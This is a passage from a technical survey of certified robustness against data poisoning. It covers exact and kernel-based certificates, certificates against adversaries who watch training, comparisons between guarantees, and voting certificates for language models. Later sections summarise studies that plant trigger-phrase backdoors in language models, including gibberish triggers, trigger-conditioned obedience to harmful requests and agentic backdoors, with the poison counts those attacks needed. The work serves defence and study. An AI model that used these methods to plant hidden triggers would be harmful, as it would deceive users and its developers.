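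Even exact intervals for the parameters leave a small gap, because the highest value of one parameter may never occur together with the highest value of another. The 2026 method by Sosnin and colleagues closes this gap by including the test in the same problem. It is a mixed-integer program, which combines on/off switches like those of Park and colleagues with ordinary variables:

- Each training example has a switch that is 1 if the adversary alters it, and at most k switches may be on.
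- Every training step has its own copy of the parameters, which equations link to the previous copy through the gradients.
- Further switches show for which examples the hinge loss is above zero, because only those examples contribute to the gradient.
- Each test example has a switch for the label the finished classifier gives it. The program maximises the number of wrong labels.

The solver divides the problem into cases and discards those that cannot lead to a more damaging attack than the best one found so far. At any time, it has an actual attack and an upper limit on the damage any attack can do. When the damage from that attack equals the limit, the certificate is exact. If time runs out first, the limit is still a sound certificate.

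The classification tests used linear models on 80 flowers with four features each and 100 artificial points with nine features each. For the artificial points, the solver proved the worst case within an hour only when the adversary could flip fewer than six labels. Sosnin and colleagues could find the exact worst case for up to about four flips by trying every combination and retraining the model each time, so solving the equations let them handle only about one more flip.

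The equations have a clearer advantage when the adversary can choose from infinitely many changes, because nobody can try them all. In a test with 320 diabetes patients, the adversary could shift 50 of the numerical labels by up to 0.5 each. The optimal attack made the training loss swing up and down instead of settling.

Earlier interval and optimisation methods could not guarantee any accuracy above 0% on these tasks. Sosnin and colleagues attribute this to the small data sets. A few tampered examples make up a large share of a small batch, so the intervals widen quickly. The interval methods therefore need much larger data sets than the exact method can handle.

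### Very wide networks

Infinitely wide networks can be analyzed without following the training steps, because training one with a suitable loss gives the same result as training a support vector machine that compares examples by a fixed measure of similarity, called the neural tangent kernel. Two inputs are similar by this measure if small changes to the network's weights tend to affect its output on both in the same way.

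*Provable Robustness of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* (2024) used this equivalence to certify networks against altered features. *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning* (Sabanayagam, Gosch and colleagues, 2024) adapted it to flipped labels in a method called LabelCert.

Write Q(x, x_i) for the similarity between a test message x and a training message x_i, and let the label y_i be 1 for spam and −1 for not spam. The support vector machine flags x if

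$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \alpha_i\, y_i\, Q(x, x_i) > 0$$

where training chooses the weights α_i between 0 and a limit C. Flipping a label has two effects. It reverses the sign of one term, and it may change all the weights. LabelCert expresses the conditions for optimal weights as part of a mixed-integer program, so the solver can search over labels and weights together.

The certificates are exact for infinitely wide networks. Sabanayagam and colleagues used them to compare network designs and unexpectedly found that, on every data set, robustness first falls as the budget grows, then stays nearly level over a middle range. According to Mohgaonkar and colleagues, LabelCert is practical only for a few hundred training examples.

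Their own method, ScaLabelCert, removes this limit by choosing C so small that

$$C \cdot \max_i \sum_{j=1}^{n} |Q(x_i, x_j)| \le 1$$

Under this condition, raising a weight never worsens the training objective, whatever the labels. Training therefore sets every weight to C, and flipping a label reverses its own term without affecting the others. The smallest successful attack flips the labels of the training messages that most strongly support the current prediction, in descending order of support, until the prediction changes.

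For example, suppose five messages support "spam" with strengths 6, 4, 3, 2 and 1, and a sixth opposes it with a strength of 2. The total is 14, and flipping a supporting message lowers it by twice that message's strength. Flipping the strongest message lowers the total to 2, and flipping the next strongest as well makes it negative, so the certified radius is 1.

The method scales to all 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10. Mohgaonkar and colleagues certified some correct predictions against up to 1,000 flipped labels, or 2% of the training set, while the partition vote of Levine and Feizi certified none against more than 500. The method also did much better than gradient intervals for a similar model.

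The neural networks behind these results are simple classifiers. With equal weights, the network labels a message by a vote of all the training messages, each weighted by its similarity to that message. For CIFAR-10, the network also had no nonlinear units, so it computed a linear function of features that another network had learned without labels. Mohgaonkar and colleagues report that a small C still gave competitive accuracy.

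Networks of ordinary width remain a problem. If the narrowest layer has w units, the network's output differs from that of the support vector machine by at most a constant times

$$\frac{\ln w}{\sqrt{w}}$$

with a probability that approaches 1 as w grows. Going from 1,000 units to a million reduces this gap only by a factor of about 16. Without the constant, a provider cannot tell whether its own network is wide enough. If the gap is larger than the margin by which a prediction survives the worst attack, the certificate may be false for the real network. Gradient intervals are sound at any width but much looser, though Mohgaonkar and colleagues also showed that they can strengthen the certificates of partition votes.

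### An adversary who watches the training

Many systems keep learning after release, for example from user feedback, so an adversary can observe how the model responds before deciding what to send next. This can help the adversary when future clean examples are random. It doesn't help if the clean examples and their order are fixed and the adversary knows them, because the adversary can then calculate the entire training run in advance.

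*Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (Bose, Lessard and colleagues, 2025) studies a learner that updates its parameters after every example. As in Valiant's malicious noise, each example comes from the adversary with a fixed probability ε, but here the adversary sees the current parameters before choosing each one.

The proof uses a function λ that assigns a number to each parameter setting. Write ℓ(θ) for the harm at the current parameters and θ′ for the parameters after the next update. Over a long run, the increases and decreases in λ nearly cancel, so adding the average change in λ to the average harm makes almost no difference. The long-run average harm is therefore at most

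$$\max_{\theta,\,z}\ \Big( \ell(\theta) + \mathbb{E}[\lambda(\theta')] - \lambda(\theta) \Big)$$

where z is the adversary's example. This holds for any λ, so the task is to find one that gives a low bound.

Take the newsletter's score again, and suppose each new verdict z moves it a fraction η of the way towards that verdict:

$$\theta' = (1-\eta)\,\theta + \eta z$$

The adversary supplies 5% of all verdicts, and 80% of the honest verdicts are "spam". If we measure harm by 1 − θ and choose λ(θ) = −θ/η, the terms with θ cancel and the expression in brackets becomes 1 − m, where m is the average incoming verdict. Since m is at least 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.76, the average harm is at most 0.24, compared with 0.20 without tampering. An adversary who always answers "not spam" reaches this limit, so watching the score gives them no advantage. With the hinge loss, however, the effect of an example depends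 on the current weights, so watching them can help the adversary.

For linear classifiers with the hinge loss, Bose and colleagues restrict λ to quadratic functions and use a solver to find a good one. They tested the certificates on pairs of classes from three image data sets, where the adversary controlled 1% to 5% of the examples. No attack they tried exceeded the certified bound. The bound applies to the average over a long run, so the classifier can do worse at particular times.

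The calculation requires the distribution of the clean examples, which is not available in advance when a system learns from live feedback. Bose and colleagues therefore used related tasks to choose the learning rate and the penalty on large weights. For example, they picked the settings that gave the best combination of accuracy and certified robustness on other pairs of digits, then used those settings to tell 1s from 7s.

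They also applied the method to a reward model, which scores a language model's answers so that further training can improve them. The model was a linear function of features from an existing language model, and it learned from ratings of how helpful or correct each answer was. With poorly chosen settings, it was vulnerable to their attacks, and the certificates were correspondingly weak. Extending the method to deep networks that learn from human feedback remains future work.

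## How to compare the guarantees of different algorithms

On CIFAR-10, Levine and Feizi's partition vote has a median radius of 392 in one version and nine in another. The first number counts flipped labels and assumes that every image is genuine, while the second counts insertions and deletions of any kind. It would be a mistake to conclude that the first version is over 40 times as robust. To compare two guarantees, a mail provider needs to know five things about each:

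- Which changes to the training data does it cover?
- Does it hold for every data set or only for one?
- Does the calculation start from the clean sample or the received one?
- Does it limit overall error or protect individual predictions?
- Is it certain, or does it hold only with some confidence or on average?

| Method | Changes covered | Holds for | Starts from | Limits | Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
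| ERM, advance bound | any replacement | every distribution | no data | overall risk | confidence, over the draw of the sample |
| After-training bound, any classifier | any replacement | one data set | received sample | overall risk | confidence, over the draw of the sample |
| Filtered support vector machine | insertions that pass the filter | one data set | clean sample | training loss | certain, if the filter keeps the clean examples |
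| Committee of Hanneke and colleagues | any replacement | every distribution with a perfect rule | no data | targeted risk | average over samples |
| Predictions with a guarantee (Balcan and colleagues) | any replacement | one data set | received sample | errors on one case | certain, if some rule is perfect |
| Partition vote | insertions, deletions | one data set | either | changes to one prediction | certain |
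| Bagging | insertions, deletions, replacements | one data set | either | changes to one prediction | confidence, over the subsamples |
| Smoothed least squares | label flips | one data set | either | changes to one prediction | certain |
| Private training | any replacement | every data set | risk without tampering | overall and targeted risk | average over the training noise |
| Gradient intervals | limited changes, or replacements that keep their place | one data set, seed and order | either | one prediction or total errors | certain |
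| Exact certificates for very wide networks | label flips | one data set | either | changes to one prediction | certain at infinite width |

Many certificates can be computed from either the clean sample or the received one. Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, stress that voting does not require clean training data. A radius of k on the received sample shows that k changes to the clean sample did not alter an answer. A provider may also want to know whether a different attack of k changes on the same clean sample could have altered the answer. Two samples that are each k changes away from the clean one can be 2k changes apart, so ruling this out requires a radius of 2k.

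A bound on the average error rate has to be multiplied by 20 before it can be compared with a bound that holds with 95% confidence. This follows from Markov's inequality, by which an error rate that averages 0.5% can exceed 10% at most one time in 20. The 21% average bound for the committee in the earlier example becomes 420%, which gives no information because an error rate is never above 100%.

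### Converting budgets

Ghitu and Wicker measure tampering by the symmetric difference, the number of examples that appear in only one of the two samples. Replacing an example therefore counts as two changes, as it does for a partition vote. Chen and colleagues count the same way.

| A certificate for | Also covers | Does not cover |
|---|---|---|
| r insertions or deletions | r/2 replacements, rounded down | a larger number of replacements |
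| r replacements | r label flips or altered texts | insertions and deletions |
| r label flips | no other kind of change | altered, inserted or deleted messages |

A radius of nine insertions or deletions therefore covers four replacements. A certificate for 392 label flips does not cover even one altered image.

ERM's bound fits the same scheme. Deleting an example can hide one error of the chosen rule ĥ, and inserting one can add an error to the best rule h*. Repeating the counting argument gives

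$$\text{errors of } \hat h \text{ on } S \;\le\; \text{errors of } h^* \text{ on } S \;+\; \text{insertions} \;+\; \text{deletions}$$

Each insertion or deletion adds 1/n to the bound and each replacement adds 2/n, so an adversary who can only insert k messages does at most half the damage that the 2k/n term allows.

Some budgets count features instead of examples. *Provable Robustness Against a Union of $\ell_0$ Adversarial Attacks* (2023) certifies predictions against a limited number of altered features, in training or test data. We can't convert such a certificate into one for whole examples without more information, because replacing one message represented by 50 word counts may change all 50.

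### From certified accuracy to risk

Suppose a vote has a certified accuracy of 60% at 20 changes, measured on 10,000 independent test cases after training on a clean sample. Once the models are trained, each test case passes or fails independently of the others, so Hoeffding's inequality applies as it does to a single fixed rule. For m test cases and a certified accuracy of a, with probability at least 1 − δ,

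$$R^{\text{tar}}_k \;\le\; 1 - a + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2m}}$$

Here the targeted risk is at most about 41.2% (40% plus 1.2 points) with 95% confidence. Overall risk is never higher than targeted risk, so the same bound applies to both.

The risk bound holds without correction only if the provider did not use the test cases to choose the settings. If it tried 20 values for the number of parts and kept the one with the highest certified accuracy on those cases, it has to replace δ with δ/20, which raises the bound to 41.7%. For bagging, Jia and colleagues allow a 0.1% chance of a false certificate, which lowers the confidence in the risk bound from 95% to 94.9%.

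### One attack cannot break everything at once

As a bound on overall risk, 41.2% can be much too pessimistic. Take three models that vote on three test cases:

| Test case | Model A | Model B | Model C | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | right | wrong | right |
| 2 | right | wrong | right | right |
| 3 | wrong | right | right | right |

Suppose the adversary can corrupt one model. Every case has a majority of one vote, so the adversary can overturn any one of them, and the certified accuracy is zero. But corrupting model A overturns only cases 1 and 2, because A was already wrong about case 3. Corrupting either of the other models also overturns only two cases, so at least one of the three predictions stays right whatever the adversary does.

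With more models, the gap can grow to almost half of all cases. If 101 models split 51 to 50 in favor of the right label on every case, and each model is right equally often, the certified accuracy at one change is again zero. But one corrupted model can overturn only the cases on which it was right, which are 51/101 of the total.

A collective certificate computes this joint worst case. For a partition vote with a budget of k insertions or deletions, Chen and colleagues look for the set C of corrupted models that does the most damage:

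$$\max_{|C|\le k}\ \#\{\text{test cases that the models in } C \text{ can overturn together}\}$$

One can write the search for the worst attack on a whole test set as an integer program with one binary variable per model. This problem is NP-hard, so for large test sets one can divide the cases into groups, find the worst attack on each group and add up the damage. The total is never less than the true worst-case damage, because it allows the adversary a different attack for each group. With one case per group, this method is the same as counting per-case certificates.

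The table gives their certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 50 models.

| Insertions or deletions | Per-case certificates | Whole test set at once | In groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 58.6% | 59.9% | 61.5% |
| 10 | 47.1% | 48.5% | 51.1% |

Treating the whole test set as one problem gives the strongest certificate in theory, but the solver ran out of time and returned a looser bound, so splitting the set into smaller problems gave stronger certificates.

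The advantage of a joint certificate over per-case certificates shrinks as the adversary's budget grows. In a test with 20 models on a banking data set, the per-case certificates allowed that one change could alter up to 401 of 10,000 predictions, while the joint worst case was 282. With five changes, the numbers were 5,314 and 5,070. An adversary with a larger budget can choose from far more combinations of models, and one of them will probably overturn most of the vulnerable predictions together.

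We can turn a collective certificate into a bound on risk with the same margin of 1.2 points, even though its calculation picks the worst attack after seeing the test cases. The attack that does the most damage across all future cases depends only on the clean sample, the learner and the distribution, so we can apply Hoeffding's inequality to that single attack. On the test set, it cannot do more damage than the collective certificate allows. For CIFAR-10 with ten changes, worst-case risk is therefore at most 50.1%, compared with 54.2% from the per-case certificates, though only the 54.2% bound also limits targeted risk.

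Ghitu and Wicker extend voting certificates to language models, where the guarantee depends on which changes count as harm. A language model writes one token (a word or part of one) at a time, and the models vote on each. Suppose 40 of 100 models vote for "add", 35 for "pour", five for a harmful word, and the rest for 20 different words. Changing three votes is enough to turn "add" into "pour", but the harmful word has to overtake both, which takes 23 changes if ties go against it. A certificate against any change of word would therefore hold for only two changed votes, although the harmful word is kept out for up to 22. Their collective certificate covers conversations with several turns and counts an attack as successful only if the adversary maintains the change across the turns. The adversary has to do this with a single budget, so the guarantee is stronger.

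### What a certificate adds to a trusted test set

Measuring certified accuracy requires test cases with trustworthy labels. A provider that has 10,000 of them can instead run its finished filter on them, and a certificate is unlikely to give a tighter bound on that filter's overall risk. If the filter gets 3% wrong, its risk is at most 4.2% with 95% confidence by the formula above, or about 3.3% by an exact binomial calculation. This holds for any learner and any tampering budget, even if the adversary wrote the entire training set, as long as the adversary has neither seen nor altered the test messages.

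But the measurement applies only to that one filter. If the provider retrains every week, last week's 3% is no guarantee against an attack on next week's data. With a bound that covers every tampering within the budget, the provider can know beforehand the most damage to expect.

A test set is also a poor way to find failures on rare or targeted messages. If one phishing message makes up a millionth of all mail, a test set of 10,000 messages has only about a 1% chance of containing it. But the provider can compute a per-case certificate for the message when it arrives, without knowing its correct label.

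Backdoors are especially hard to detect by measuring overall accuracy. Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, analyse a single artificial neuron trained on two normally distributed classes, where the adversary adds a trigger to a share π of one class and relabels those examples. Accuracy on clean inputs changes only in proportion to π², so halving π quarters an already small change. The attack weakens more slowly. An adversary with a hundredth of the poisoned examples needs a trigger ten times as strong against a linear classifier, but only about three times as strong against a neuron that learns its own features.

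Language models show a similar pattern. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) found in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* that poisoned models matched clean ones on ordinary tests, and that the backdoor weakened sharply at lower poisoning rates but did not vanish.

### Fixed counts and fractions

Most of the bounds on overall risk depend on the poisoned fraction k/n, so a fixed number of poisoned examples should matter less as the training set grows. An experiment with language models in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) seems to contradict this. Souly, Rando and colleagues trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and planted 100, 250 or 500 documents designed to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The attack failed with 100 documents but succeeded with 250 at every model size, although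 the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest models and 0.00016% for the largest.

The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their fraction of the data when Souly and colleagues fine-tuned a finished model to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference. They tested only simple behaviours, and did not test whether backdoors planted in pretraining survive the later training that turns a language model into an assistant. Further training on clean text weakened one of their backdoors.

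A bound in k/n would not rule out any of this, even if it applied to language models. A filter can satisfy a bound of B on overall error and still misclassify every case in a group that makes up a share B or less of all cases, as with the new bank's mail. As n grows and k stays fixed, the tampering term shrinks, and so does the largest group in which the adversary can cause every case to be misclassified. Texts containing a trigger that almost never occurs in ordinary text are still a small enough group to fall below that limit.

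The counting argument for ERM also suggests why the number of planted examples an attack needs need not grow with n. To reverse the label of a newsletter, the adversary has to outnumber its genuine copies, and a larger sample contains more of them. A made-up trigger phrase has no genuine copies, so if the class of rules can treat the phrase separately, a few planted examples determine its label however large the sample is. For language models, this argument is only an analogy. They minimise an unbounded loss and can fit almost any text, so the 2k/n bound does not apply to them.

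The fraction of training data that is corrupted does affect a model's overall quality. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) corrupted a share ε of the pretraining text and measured how much worse the models became at predicting clean text. This decline grew roughly as a power of ε. They prove that the exponent should usually be 2 if the training objective changes smoothly with ε, because the loss is flat around its minimum. But the measured exponents were not whole numbers and varied with model size and training time. They suggest that this is due to rare but influential examples in the data.

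Neither the number nor the fraction of tampered examples fully determines how much harm they do. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that adding clean data can make a backdoor stronger. In one experiment, they put a white patch on 500 training images of the digits 0 to 4 and labelled them all 7. The training data also included correctly labelled images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 without this patch. The trained network classified 9.8% of test images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 as 7 when they had the patch. When 9,000 clean images of 0 to 4 were added to the training data, the figure rose to 60.5%, while the network almost never made this mistake on images without the patch.

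Clarke and colleagues propose that the clean images let the network learn that the patch, rather than the digit, accounts for the label 7. In the poisoned images alone, either could account for it, because the patch always appears on a digit from 0 to 4. In their experiments with language models, too few poisoned examples had no effect however much clean data they added, and when the poisoned fraction was very low, more clean data weakened the backdoor again. They also cite an earlier study in which a backdoor failed when less than about 5% of the human feedback used for training was poisoned.

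Unlike the radius for a single model, the radius for partition voting grows in proportion to the amount of data if each part keeps the same size, because ten times as much data means ten times as many parts. A unanimous vote of 501 models withstands 250 inserted documents, but this would require training 501 language models from scratch, each on a small part of the text, and running all of them for every answer. Ghitu and Wicker apply voting only to later stages of training, and even there the time needed to answer remains an open problem.

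### Measuring looseness with attacks

The gap between a certificate and the most damaging known attack shows how loose the certificate could be. The gap may be due to a loose proof, a weak attack or both.

A comparison between an attack and a certificate is fair only if both use the same learner, data, budget and measure of harm. For example, poisoning the training set once and counting the errors makes certified accuracy look looser than it is. The correct test runs a new attack and trains a new classifier for every test case.

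If different attacks do similar damage, that is some evidence that they are close to the worst case. Suya and colleagues ran four kinds of attack on linear classifiers and found that, on the same data set, they mostly did similar damage. A stronger attack could still exist, since all four could share a weakness.

Some certificates are called tight even though a real adversary might do far less harm. Chen and colleagues call a certificate tight if it is the best limit derivable from the votes and the list of examples each model trained on. They still assume that changing one example is enough to control a model, and the flip counts of Mohgaonkar and colleagues show that this assumption can be very pessimistic.

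Exact certificates settle the comparison where they are feasible to compute. Sosnin and colleagues suggest using them on small problems to find where the faster methods lose precision.

An attack can also show that a bound for one learner does not hold for another. Inserting 3% poisoned emails into the Enron data raised the test error of a support vector machine by about 32 percentage points. For ERM with the 0-1 loss, the same insertions could add at most three points to the error on the clean training emails. A provider that trains a support vector machine therefore cannot rely on the advance bound for ERM.
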